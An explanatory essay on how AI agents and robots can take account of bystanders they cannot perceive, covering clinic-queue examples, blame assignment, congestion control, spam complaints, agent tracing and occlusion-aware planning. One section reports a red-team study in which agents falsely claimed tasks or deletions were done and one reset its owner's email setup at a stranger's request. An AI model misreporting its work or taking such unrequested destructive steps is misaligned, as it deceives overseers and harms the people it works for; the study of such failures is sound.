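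The same gap between single acts and totals appears in technical work on limiting what an AI system can do. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, discusses how to restrict an AI to actions that barely change the world, and how people might still get large benefits from such systems. In one example, a laser can deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, but only if it is aimed with two correct coordinates. Two AIs calculate one coordinate each. Each AI counts as low-impact on the assumption that nobody will use the other's answer, because a laser with only one correct coordinate misses. With both answers, people can deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein want this large effect, but two systems that each pass their own test for low impact could produce an unwanted one in the same way.

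### Robots that are harmless alone

Robots can also cause harm that appears only when their actions combine. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* notes that existing research had dealt with one agent at a time. With several agents, people give feedback on their combined behaviour, and somebody then has to work out whose actions caused the problem. Choudhury, Saisubramanian, Zhang and Zilberstein (2024) proposed a method in which the agents coordinate to reduce joint side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) write in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* that the kind of optimisation this method relies on becomes intractable for large problems.

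Rustagi and Saisubramanian use a central monitor instead. In their main example, warehouse robots carry shelves to a counter. Any one of them can pass through a narrow corridor without bothering anybody, but several with large shelves block it for human workers. Their method has four steps:

1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores side effects.
2. The monitor estimates a penalty for the combined plans.
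3. A second component divides that penalty among the robots according to how much each could have done to reduce it.
4. The robots plan again, still putting their tasks first but now trying to avoid their share of the penalty.

The third step compares the actual penalty with the lowest one a robot could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the calculation for robot i is:

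bᵢ = ½ × (largest possible penalty + actual penalty − lowest penalty robot i could achieve)

Blameᵢ = actual penalty × bᵢ / (sum of all the robots' b values)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three robots in a corridor incur a penalty of 10, and the largest possible penalty is 12. Two of them carry large shelves, and either could cut the penalty to 4 by carrying a small one instead. The third already carries a small shelf and can't reduce the penalty. The b values are 9, 9 and 6, so the blame is 3.75 for each of the first two robots and 2.5 for the third. The formula therefore assigns some blame to the third robot even though it couldn't have reduced the penalty.

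Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the blame method on two small wheeled robots in a room whose layout made some side effects unavoidable. When the robots planned only for their tasks, about 40% of the states they encountered involved a side effect. With the blame method, the figure fell to about 10%. A rival method, which builds consideration for others into each robot's reward, did slightly worse than ignoring side effects, at about 47%. The researchers attributed this to the joint penalty being smaller when there are few robots, which made each robot less cautious. In simulations with more robots, replanning for half of them was enough to reduce the penalty consistently.

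These results support the view, since no robot could have found the blocked corridor from its own task model. But the monitor needs two things that are hard to get for software agents. It has to cover every robot. That is feasible in a warehouse with one operator, but nobody monitors all the assistants phoning a clinic. It also needs a model of the side effect, either built in or learned from human feedback, so somebody must already know that blocked corridors are a problem.

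The benefit of removing one agent also depends on how the harm grows with their number. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that the penalty levels off, because an eleventh robot hardly makes a difference in a corridor that ten have already blocked. Removing one robot therefore achieves little. But when four copies are calling a busy clinic, removing any one of them cuts the average time from 60 minutes to 30, so even partial restraint would help a lot.

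### Choosing for every copy at once

The main reply to this view is that a copy can assume the others exist, without having to detect them, and choose as if it were setting a policy for all of them.

This idea has more force for software than for people. Someone who asks "What if everyone did that?" usually knows that everyone won't, and that staying off the phone won't stop others from using it. What one copy of a model does is a good guide to what the other copies will do, even though users word their requests differently and models' answers usually include some randomness.

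*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, contains a version of this idea. It describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions send Claude messages. It recommends imagining that 1,000 users have sent the same message and asking which response would be best for all of them.

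In Anthropic's example, the users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most are probably curious or concerned about safety, and the information is easy to find, so it is probably fine for Claude to tell them what not to mix. Other tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million could use its help to harm others.

This exercise is about who might be sending a message, and not directly about bystanders. It also uses proportions, so the number of senders normally doesn't change the best response. If one sender in 1,000 is dangerous, a million senders bring a thousand times the harm and benefit that 1,000 do. At the clinic, everyone who asks for an early appointment has a good reason, so checking the senders' intentions would find nothing wrong. The outcome there depends on how many people ask and where their enquiries go.

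Anthropic does consider combined effects elsewhere in the document. It warns that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It also says Claude's scale is a reason to be cautious about acting independently, since errors can compound or be repeated across conversations. It lists the number of people affected as a factor in judging a harm, and it wants Claude to consider third parties as well as users. A model could combine these points and apply them to a phone call to a clinic, though Anthropic's own examples concern larger matters.

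Suppose a town has eight clinics, each with a desk like the one above, and four users an hour ask their assistants for the earliest appointment. The table compares three rules that every copy might follow.

| Rule | Extra enquiries per hour | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Contact all eight clinics | 4 at every desk | 60 minutes at every desk |
| Contact the two at the top of the list | 4 at two desks, none at six | 60 minutes at two desks, 12 at six |
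| Contact two at random | 1 at every desk | 15 minutes at every desk |

The second rule would do little harm if one person followed it, but copies that use the same list all choose the same two clinics. The third rule allows the same number of calls and avoids this problem by making the copies' choices differ. So a policy for all copies may have to include some randomness, which wouldn't occur to an agent planning only for itself.

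The third rule also has a drawback. If each clinic is equally likely to have the earliest appointment, a copy that contacts two of the eight will find it only one time in four. The 15 other callers at each desk save 45 minutes each compared with the first rule. Most people would probably think that trade worthwhile, but each user would still prefer an assistant that tried all eight, and Anthropic tells Claude that failing to help usually has a downside.

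A copy could make this comparison only if it knew roughly how many other copies were working in the same town and how busy the desks were. Contacting all eight clinics might be harmless where few people use assistants. A developer could estimate the number of copies from its own records and give it to each copy, but would have to learn from the clinics how busy the desks were. As long as somebody supplies these numbers, the reply is a good answer to the claim that an agent must detect an aggregate harm to avoid it.

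### When the copies come from different developers

The reply has a problem when the four assistants come from four different developers. Each developer correctly calculates that if all of its own copies contacted all eight clinics, each desk would get one extra enquiry an hour, and the average time would rise from 12 minutes to 15. That seems acceptable, so all four adopt the rule, and the average time rises to an hour.

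A developer could widen the question to cover every company's agents. Parfit's principle gives some reason to do this, because it concerns sets of acts and makes no exception for acts by other companies' products. But the answer would only identify a good rule for everybody to follow. A developer can make its own copies follow that rule, but not its competitors' copies.

Suppose one developer switches to contacting two clinics at random while the other three don't change. Each desk then receives 18.25 enquiries an hour, and the average wait falls from 60 minutes to about 34. Everyone gains from the shorter wait, including the competitors' users, who can still choose from all eight clinics. But users of the developer that switched find the earliest appointment only one time in four, and some of them may change to another assistant.

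Only the clinic receives all these enquiries, so it could act without knowing any developer's policy. Shahidi and colleagues describe a precedent on the web, where Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, lets their owners charge automated agents for access. They compare this to a tax on pollution, since whoever imposes a burden on others has to pay for it. To do the same, a clinic would have to recognise AI callers and set a price that changed with the load, because in the queue example an extra enquiry adds 45 minutes to other callers' waiting when the desk is quiet and nine hours when it is nearly full. The clinic would receive the payment, so the people on hold would benefit only if the charge discouraged some calls or paid for another receptionist.

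## The view that software records its effects but lacks a way to report them back

The third view holds that a clinic shouldn't have to protect itself by charging AI callers, without help from the companies whose products are calling. An assistant's software logs every call it places and every slot it books, and the clinic's systems record how long people waited and which appointments went unused. Defenders of this view conclude that all that's missing is a way to connect the two sets of records and report the effects back, which they consider an engineering problem.

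The premise that software records its effects is only half true. A software agent's log of a call to a clinic may contain the time, the words exchanged and the slot booked, but another caller who gave up on hold would appear only in the clinic's phone records, if anywhere. A channel for reporting effects back therefore has to combine records from different organisations, which takes agreement as well as engineering. Still, the internet has had two such channels for decades, and neither requires the sender to perceive anyone.

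### Slowing down when packets go missing

Computers send data over the internet in small packets. Routers along the way hold packets in a queue and discard any that arrive when the queue is full. The receiving computer acknowledges the packets it gets, so a missing acknowledgement is evidence that a packet was lost and the route is probably overloaded. In the late 1980s, after parts of the network had slowed almost to a halt, engineers introduced congestion control, a rule for responding to missing acknowledgements. The sender raises its rate by a fixed amount at each step while packets are getting through, and halves it when one goes missing.

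Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 10 units of traffic, and one uses four times as much of it as the other.

| Moment | Sender A | Sender B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link is full and packets go missing | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Both senders halve their rates | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Each has added 2.5, and the link is full again | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Both halve again | 3.25 | 1.75 | 5 | 1.5 |
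| Each has added 2.5 again | 5.75 | 4.25 | 10 | 1.5 |

Halving closes half the gap each time, because the faster sender gives up more. Adding equal amounts then leaves the gap as it was. Two more rounds would bring it below 0.4. If both senders gave up the same fixed amount instead, the gap would stay at 6 however often the link filled. So the two end up with nearly equal shares, although neither has any information about the other. (The example assumes that both lose packets at the same moment and speed up equally fast. On real links a sender with a shorter route tends to speed up faster and get more, and many newer versions of the rule use other signals or other amounts.)

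A clinic's booking system could send a similar signal. Web servers already have a standard response code for a client that has made too many requests, and the response can include a time to try again. A copy that makes one enquiry has no rate to halve, so each developer would have to apply the rule to its whole fleet. If the developers responded to a busy signal by holding back every second enquiry, the overloaded desk in the earlier example would receive 17 an hour instead of 19, and the average time would fall from an hour to 20 minutes. This works as well with four developers as with one, because none of them needs to know what the others are doing.

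For the signal to work, every assistant has to obey it. Internet senders are supposed to slow down when packets are lost, and one that didn't would take capacity from those that did. Most do slow down, largely because the rule is built into operating systems that few people alter. But each developer writes its own assistant, so a clinic might have to refuse enquiries from assistants whose developers ignored the signal.

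The more basic objection is that packet loss measures load rather than welfare. The sender gets the same signal whether an overloaded router drops a packet from a film or from a video call to a doctor. At the clinic, the queue gets shorter when sick people hang up, so a busy signal could clear because the harm has already happened. The clinic can also lose an appointment to a booking that an assistant never released, even when nobody is waiting. Load is close enough to the harm to be useful for crowding, but other harms need a channel that carries some information about what people mind.

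### A button that reaches the sender

Email has a way to report unwanted messages back to their sender. The *Deliverability guides* from Resend, a company that sends email for other businesses, describe how it works at Yahoo. When a user clicks "report spam", Yahoo sends a report in a standard format to an address that the sender has registered, and the sender can then take that person off its list. Yahoo finds the address using a cryptographic signature that ties the message to the sender's domain, so the user doesn't have to find out who sent the message or where to complain.

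Gmail lets a sender look up the percentage of its messages that reached active users' inboxes and that those users then marked as spam, according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*. A sender that labels its campaigns can also see which ones people are reporting. *Yahoo Sender Hub now with Insights* (2025), from the trade blog Spam Resource, reported that Yahoo had also begun showing senders their complaint rate and the volume of mail that reached inboxes.

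The providers tolerate very few complaints. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to keep the complaint rate below 0.1%, or 10 complaints per 10,000 messages, and never let it reach 0.3%. Penalties increase gradually for bulk senders, defined as those that have sent about 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within a day, even once. Above 0.1%, their mail is less likely to reach the inbox. Above 0.3%, they also lose access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* sets the limit at 0.3%. Many senders used to treat rates between Google's two figures as acceptable, according to the trade site emailexpert's *Mailbox Providers*, but Gmail's tools now display a warning as soon as the rate passes 0.1%.

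These limits are strict for junk mail but might be far too loose for agents. The imagined fleet that harmed 1,000 people with a million messages drew 20 complaints, a rate of 0.002%. That is a fiftieth of Gmail's lower limit, so the fleet would pass.

Complaints change senders' behaviour because the mailbox provider controls whether their messages reach the inbox. If a company's offers annoy people, its invoices may end up in the spam folder too. The provider also has its own reason to enforce the limits, since its users dislike spam.

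A complaint rate can fall even when the problem continues. Google warns that a high rate can suddenly drop to zero because Gmail has started sending most of the messages straight to spam, leaving few in inboxes for people to see and report. The same could happen with phone calls. South Korea's health insurer now lets its staff hang up on AI callers, and if they do so routinely, complaints may stop while the calls continue.

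### What agents would need

Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed much of the equivalent for agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers three measures: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and logs of activity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends this to shared systems outside the agent, which would tie actions to an agent or its user, shape how agents interact with others, and help people detect and remedy harm. For a bystander to get a complaint through, four parts would have to be in place:

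1. an identifier that the bystander can see
2. a contact that accepts complaints from people who aren't customers
3. logs that link the effect to an action
4. someone with a duty to respond

Few software agents reliably identify themselves to the people and websites they deal with. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. Programs normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable strings and network addresses that a website can check, while six use strings like those of an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically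 so that websites can verify their source.

The Index covers documentation and did not test behaviour, so some of the 21 agents may disclose more than their developers document. The assistant that called the South Korean insurer did introduce itself as an AI. Many of the agents that businesses build for themselves let the business decide whether to disclose.

A name alone does little to help a complainant find out who is responsible. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis, imagines a server log in which an intruder has identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent", and notes that this doesn't settle whether Anthropic directed the intrusion or the agent was working for some other company. The name could also be false, since anyone can type one into a log. A signature like ChatGPT Agent's would confirm which product made the request, but a clinic might also need a code identifying the particular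 task.

A receptionist who learned the product's name and looked for a contact would probably find a help page written for its customers. Staufer and colleagues contacted the companies in the Index and gave them four weeks to correct their entries. By the time of publication, 23% had responded, and only four had offered substantive comments. A single clinic with a blocked phone line would presumably have less influence than researchers about to publish findings on the companies' own products.

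The logs have gaps too. Ten of the 30 agents show detailed traces of their actions, but 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a limit. Developers may keep fuller records than they show. Even a full record may not lead back to the person who started the task. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses another company's add-on to call an outside service. The log shows the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain. If an assistant hands its phone calls to a specialist calling service, a clinic's complaint might reach only that service.

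Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, list what investigators would need: who authorised the agent, where and how it ran, how its configuration changed, which policies applied to it, and where in a chain of agents something went wrong. All of this concerns the agent's side. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, ask for a longer record, called decision–action lineage, that runs from the source data through the decision and the action to the effect, and then to feedback. The last two items are the ones a bystander needs, and a developer can't fill them in from its own logs.

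### Matching a complaint to a session

Even if a clinic does complain, the agent may be hard to trace to an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty as an observability gap. The affected party can observe what the agent did but not whose account is behind it. The vendor, the company that hosts the agent's language model, has logs tied to accounts but can't observe what the agent did in the outside world. In one example, a badly configured agent that monitors prices overwhelms another company's server. The server's owner has a record of the traffic but can't link it to the account responsible. The paper identifies the same gap in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI was separately examining anomalies in one of its own evaluations, and the source became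 clear only when the two investigations connected.

The researchers propose to close the gap by planting a marker:

1. An authorised party, such as a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive string where the agent will read it, for example the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message.
2. It notes when the agent read the string, and sends the string and a narrow time window to the vendors.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
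4. A vendor that finds a match can warn the account holder, slow the agent down or suspend it.

When nobody tried to evade the search, it recovered every reference code that the researchers had put into a text conversation. On the phone, speech recognition may garble a code before it reaches the model. For such cases the researchers use markers of meaning or style, such as the speaker's mood or the way they frame a request. Each marker is common, but a combination can be distinctive. In tests on synthetic text conversations, a search for at least three of five planted properties found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. If 10,000 other sessions were active during the period searched, that would produce about 150 false matches alongside the true one. Requiring six of nine properties would cut the false matches to about 20, but would find only 79% of the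 marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for people to review before anyone takes action.

A clinic might sometimes not need to plant a marker. The researchers accept any sufficiently long string from the agent's input as a marker if it is unique within the window. The booking reference that the clinic issued on Monday might qualify, as long as the vendor still had its logs on Thursday, when the slot went unused.

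The method covers only agents whose models run on a vendor's servers. Only authorised parties can request a search, so the clinic would need one of them to ask on its behalf. The method also identifies one session at a time. For the overloaded desk, even a perfect search would return four accounts that had each sent one reasonable enquiry. Tracing helps with the unreleased slot, but a busy signal would work better for the queue.

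Even a correct match doesn't settle who must act on it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that people can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have nobody to hold legally responsible. It calls for a reliable way, subject to due process, to trace an action to a definite person or organisation, and concedes that this person or organisation may be a front for whoever is really responsible. Responsibility can also be hard to place when everyone is acting in good faith. Staufer and colleagues note that when a business builds an agent on another company's platform, the platform can't anticipate every use and the business can't inspect the model. Each could refer a complainant to the other. The simplest answer would be to give the first duty to act to whoever holds the account logs, because that party can at least find out whom to ask next. Email needed no such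 rule, since the mailbox provider could already impose a penalty. An appointment platform shared by many clinics could fill the mailbox provider's role for web bookings, but ordinary phone calls have no obvious counterpart.

### Complaints that nobody makes

People can't complain about an agent if they don't know that one was involved. Tang and Saadé write that most users, and even administrators, may not know whether a person, an agent or both carried out an action. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, the Index's lead author, says that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and content-scraping bots apart. Disclosure would let the receptionist report the call, but it wouldn't help the patient who is told that nothing is free until next week, because she never comes into contact with the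 agent or its booking.

One reply is that somebody else can notice the harm for her. If the booking were labelled as made by an assistant and carried the task's code, the clinic's software could count how many labelled slots went unused and report the figure to the developer, without any individual having to suspect anything. The clinic could report abandoned calls in the same way, though it couldn't tell from that figure whether assistants were the cause. The lack of individual complaints is therefore a less serious problem where an institution records the harm than where people meet agents on their own, like the local resident in Bhatt's example whom an agent asks to photograph a river.

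A channel for reactions also raises privacy problems, because it collects information about people who never agreed to use the product. Yahoo's reports let an email sender identify and remove the person who complained. Gmail's complaint rates don't identify anyone. Google may also leave out data on days when a sender's volume is low, to protect its users, so someone who sends a few hundred messages may learn nothing. An assistant might contact a given clinic only twice a week, and with so few calls even a complaint rate could reveal who had complained. Developers could pool complaints from many clinics, but they would then lose the detail about what went wrong at each one.

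Tracing a call to an account may also compromise the user's privacy by revealing who phoned a clinic and why. Chocron and colleagues limit this exposure by having the vendor run the search on its own systems, so the party that asks sees nothing from unrelated sessions, and agents don't have to disclose their owners continuously. A complaint channel has one advantage over a robot that reads faces in a corridor, because it needs information only from people who choose to complain.

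### When the agent's report is wrong

The simplest way to report effects back would be for each agent to list its own side effects when it finishes a task, but these reports may be unreliable. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a test in which they invited 20 AI researchers in February 2026 to interact with a group of agents for two weeks and try to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging, and they had their own email accounts and extensive control over their own machines. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Some reported that they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

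In the study's first case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it reset its email setup and announced that the reset was complete. Nobody had properly verified that the secret was gone, and the owner, who hadn't asked for any of this, was left with an agent that could no longer use email.

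Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, not estimating how common they are, so their study doesn't measure how often agents misreport. The agents also had more freedom than OpenClaw's security guidance recommends. But even one false report shows that a developer can't treat an agent's closing message as evidence of what happened.

Defenders of the view can accept this, because their case depends on logs. The assistant that booked two slots might tell its user only about Tuesday at 9.40, but the tool results would still contain both bookings, and ordinary code could compare them with the closing message without asking the model. However, a tool result of "request accepted" doesn't always mean that the other system did what the agent asked. The most reliable record is the clinic's own diary. To learn whether its assistant left slots unused, a developer would have to get that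 information from clinics in a form that didn't expose their patients.

Another episode from the same study shows a simple case of the channel working. An agent told to check its email and respond when appropriate kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had specified when it should stop. The researchers first told it to devise its own way of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. Getting the instruction right took several days of such adjustments. This happened in a laboratory where the people affected could reach the agent's owner on the same chat server, which strangers receiving the repeated replies could not have done.

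Both of the internet's channels also work only after some harm has occurred. Congestion control relies on lost packets, and a spam report relies on an annoyed recipient. This is acceptable when each harm is small and the same situation recurs thousands of times, because early complaints can protect people who come later. But complaints can't restore the first patient's lost appointment, and they protect no one when an agent's action is irreversible and never repeated.

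## The view that an agent can plan for people it cannot see

An irreversible action needs a safeguard before it happens. The fourth view holds that an agent can provide one by working out whom an action is likely to affect and choosing an action those people could accept. Its defenders can cite robots as a precedent. Cameras cannot see through walls, so a robot that accounted only for people it had detected would eventually run into someone at a corner.

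### A corner that may hide someone

Suppose the hospital robot is coming up to a corner and somebody could be standing just beyond it. A cautious planner treats the hidden spot as occupied and keeps the robot slow enough to stop short of it:

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d

Here v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time, a its braking rate, and d the distance to the nearest place where a person could be standing out of view. The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Solving for the speed gives:

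v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) derives this limit for a car passing parked vehicles, but the limit isn't specific to cars. If the hospital robot reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s², it can travel at about 1.56 m/s, a brisk walk, when it has 2 metres of clear distance, and at about 0.62 m/s when it has 0.5 metres.

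Those figures are for a hidden person who stands still. Somebody walking towards the robot covers part of the clear distance while the robot reacts and brakes. The table compares the two cases, using an illustrative walking speed of 1 m/s.

| Clear distance | Speed limit if the person stands still | Speed limit if the person walks towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.56 m/s | 0.79 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.30 m/s |
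| 0.5 m | 0.62 m/s | 0 |

In the last row, the person covers the whole half metre during the robot's reaction time, so no speed is low enough. For a pedestrian who steps out sideways, Graubohm and colleagues first work out whether the person could reach the car's path before the front of the car has passed, and apply the limit only if so. They also note that a pedestrian can walk into the side of a car that has already stopped, which no speed limit can prevent.

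*OA-MPC* (Firoozi, Mir and colleagues, 2022) presents a full planner that accounts for hidden people who may be moving. When two neighbouring laser readings differ sharply, there is probably an edge with hidden space behind it. The planner places imaginary pedestrians along that edge and expands the area they could occupy in every direction at an assumed top speed. The robot must stay out of this area unless it is stationary. Every plan must also end with the robot at rest, though it normally replans long before then. In trials with a small wheeled robot, the planner took wider turns around corners and obstacles than an ordinary one. In simulation, a higher assumed speed made the robot keep further away.

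This kind of caution can prevent a near miss when somebody does appear. In a simulation from *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), a pedestrian walked out from between two parked cars. The planner that kept track of hidden areas stopped and let the person cross, while a version without that feature swerved and missed them by 0.3 metres.

These planners slow down or swing wide without having detected anybody. In effect, their designers have added someone who may not exist to the list of people that Sisbot and colleagues' planner relied on. So a planner can account for a person its sensors haven't detected. It still needs a sensor to find the corner, and a software agent would need some other way to tell where people might be.

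### Adding other people's prospects to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, propose one way to give unseen people weight in software. Their method applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At every step before the last, the agent gets its ordinary reward multiplied by a number α₁. At the last step it gets:

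α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

The agent leaves the world in state s′. Each V is a guess about somebody else, and V(s′) is the total reward that person could expect from s′ onward. P(V) is the probability that the guess is right, so the sum is an average over everything the agent's designers think other people might want. The factor γ discounts later rewards. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else. The formula doesn't require a list of named people, because the guesses can represent several people or several possibilities about one person.

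The researchers tested the idea in a small grid world where agents make boxes, each of which requires wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. In one experiment, two agents worked at the same time. The first learned its behaviour, while the second followed a fixed routine. The experiment used a version of the formula that counts the other agent's reward at every step. With α₁ set to 1, the results depended on α₂ as follows.

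| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 point and raises the second's by 90, so it is worth doing once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by another 8 points and raises the second's by 8, so it is worth doing only when α₂ exceeds 1. A small α₂ was therefore enough to produce nearly all the benefit. In another experiment, where the second agent arrived after the first had left, high values of α₂ made the first agent carry extra materials to the factory for its successor, which considerably reduced its own reward.

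The second appointment that the assistant accepted and never released has the same structure as the key. Suppose releasing it takes the assistant 1 point of effort, and there is a 60% chance that another patient wants it. If the appointment would be worth 50 points to that patient, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 50 = 30, so with α₁ and γ at 1 the assistant should release it whenever α₂ exceeds 1/30. The assistant can calculate this without knowing who the patient is.

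The people on hold are harder to include. A formula that scores only the final state leaves them out, because the line is free again by then. The version that counts rewards at every step can include them, but the agent must estimate how busy the desk is and, when other assistants are calling too, choose as if it were deciding for every copy of itself.

In both key experiments, the first agent's formula contained the correct account of what the second agent wanted. The results therefore show what an agent does with a good guess, but not how it could get one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest watching the environment, running simulations or asking large numbers of people, and list the lack of a realistic method as a limitation. A language model has a source their agents lacked, because its training text includes many accounts of what annoys receptionists and patients. But its guesses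 can be plausible and still be wrong about a particular clinic.

### Inferring preferences from how people left things

An agent may also find evidence about absent people in the place where it works. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, which suggests she took care to avoid it.

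The algorithm turns this into a calculation:

1. It takes a candidate set of preferences for Alice, with a weight for each feature of the room, such as broken vases or standing on carpet.
2. It works out how likely someone with those preferences would be to take each possible series of steps, allowing for some mistakes.
3. It adds up the probabilities of every series that ends with the room as the robot found it.
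4. It adjusts the weights to make that total as large as possible, with some preference for weights that seemed likely beforehand.
5. It combines the resulting weights with the robot's instructions.

The third step is the important one. If s₀ is the room as found and θ is the set of weights, it reads:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), summed over every past that ends in s₀

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why an intact vase is informative. Suppose the vase would survive 95% of the time if Alice cared about it, but only 20% of the time if she didn't, because the shortest route goes through it. If the robot starts out considering the two possibilities equally likely, finding the vase intact raises the probability that she cares from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. The robot learns much less from the carpet, since the room would look the same whatever Alice thought of walking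 on it.

The inference can also identify changes that people want. In another test, a toy train needed a new battery to keep running. Two methods that penalised changes to the room treated using the battery as a side effect, so they let the train stop unless they were instructed to keep it running. The algorithm by Shah and colleagues inferred from the running train and a missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run, so it supplied the other battery.

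A booking system could contain similar evidence. A clinic's diary might be full for two weeks except for two slots at half past eight every morning. Patients who wanted early appointments would have booked those slots if the clinic had let them, so the staff are probably keeping the slots for urgent cases. An assistant that found a way to book one could leave an urgent patient without an appointment.

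The method fails for things that people never had a chance to disturb. In one test, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. It would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm learned nothing from finding it intact, and the robot broke it. When the researchers no longer gave the algorithm Alice's starting position, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, so the robot avoided it.

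Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic, including that the algorithm starts with a complete model of how the environment works and a hand-written list of features that might matter. Their method also requires people to have left some trace. An office diary reflects the staff's habits, but it has no record of a caller who gave up on hold last week.

### A written rule about non-users

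OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a section on controlling side effects. The October 2025 version tells the assistant to favour approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to the user and to non-users, and easy to reverse where possible. The section has the document's highest level of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override it.

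When the assistant remains unsure, it should make reasonable assumptions "while ensuring acceptability across plausible scenarios". A robot does something similar at a blind corner. If the assistant can't tell whether another patient wants the slot, it should act in a way that would be acceptable if one did.

The rest of the section, however, contains little about non-users. It describes a bad surprise as a lasting harm that the *user* might not have intended, and its worked examples concern the user's own email and tax details. Elsewhere the document forbids the assistant to pursue its own goals, which limits how much it may do for strangers. The assistant could return the key, but it would probably need an instruction to carry wood to the factory for whoever came next.

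OpenAI keeps revising its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) presents the guidance on side effects as considerations for the model to balance against finishing the task quickly and well. It also acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully follow the Spec, because training can lag behind the text, can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and can't cover every situation.

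The same article introduces scenarios for testing compliance, with a few examples for as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement over successive models, and attributes a small part of it to judging older models by newer rules. This is some evidence that writing down a norm and training towards it has an effect. It is weak evidence about bystanders, because OpenAI reports compliance by section, and a score for the section on side effects would combine harm to users, such as deleted files, with harm to strangers, such as wasted time.

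### Guesses that nothing corrects

A robot's sensors show within seconds whether anyone was behind the corner. Firoozi and colleagues prove that new sensor readings never enlarge the area where a hidden person could be at a given future moment. A software assistant's guess about people it can't see may never be checked in this way. For example, an assistant might fill in web forms instead of phoning clinics because it assumes that receptionists prefer forms, when at many clinics the staff have to retype each one by hand. If nobody reports this, later copies of the assistant will keep making the same mistake. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the danger that designers with a wrong picture of other people may believe an agent is protecting those people when it isn't.

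The assistant can sometimes make the right decision from a very bad guess. With α₂ at 1, it would still release the second slot if it estimated the expected benefit to other patients at 2 points instead of 30. Accuracy matters more when the interests are closely balanced, as in deciding how many clinics to contact. It matters most when the guess has the wrong sign, as with the web forms, because caring more about the receptionists would then make the assistant send more forms.

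One protection against such errors is to use guesses mainly as reasons to hold back. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a version of their formula that lowers the agent's reward if it leaves others worse off than they were at the start, but does not raise it if it leaves them better off. In their example, several agents will each want to play with a doll. The first agent moves the doll closer to most of the others under the original formula, but puts it back where it was under the restrained version, because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

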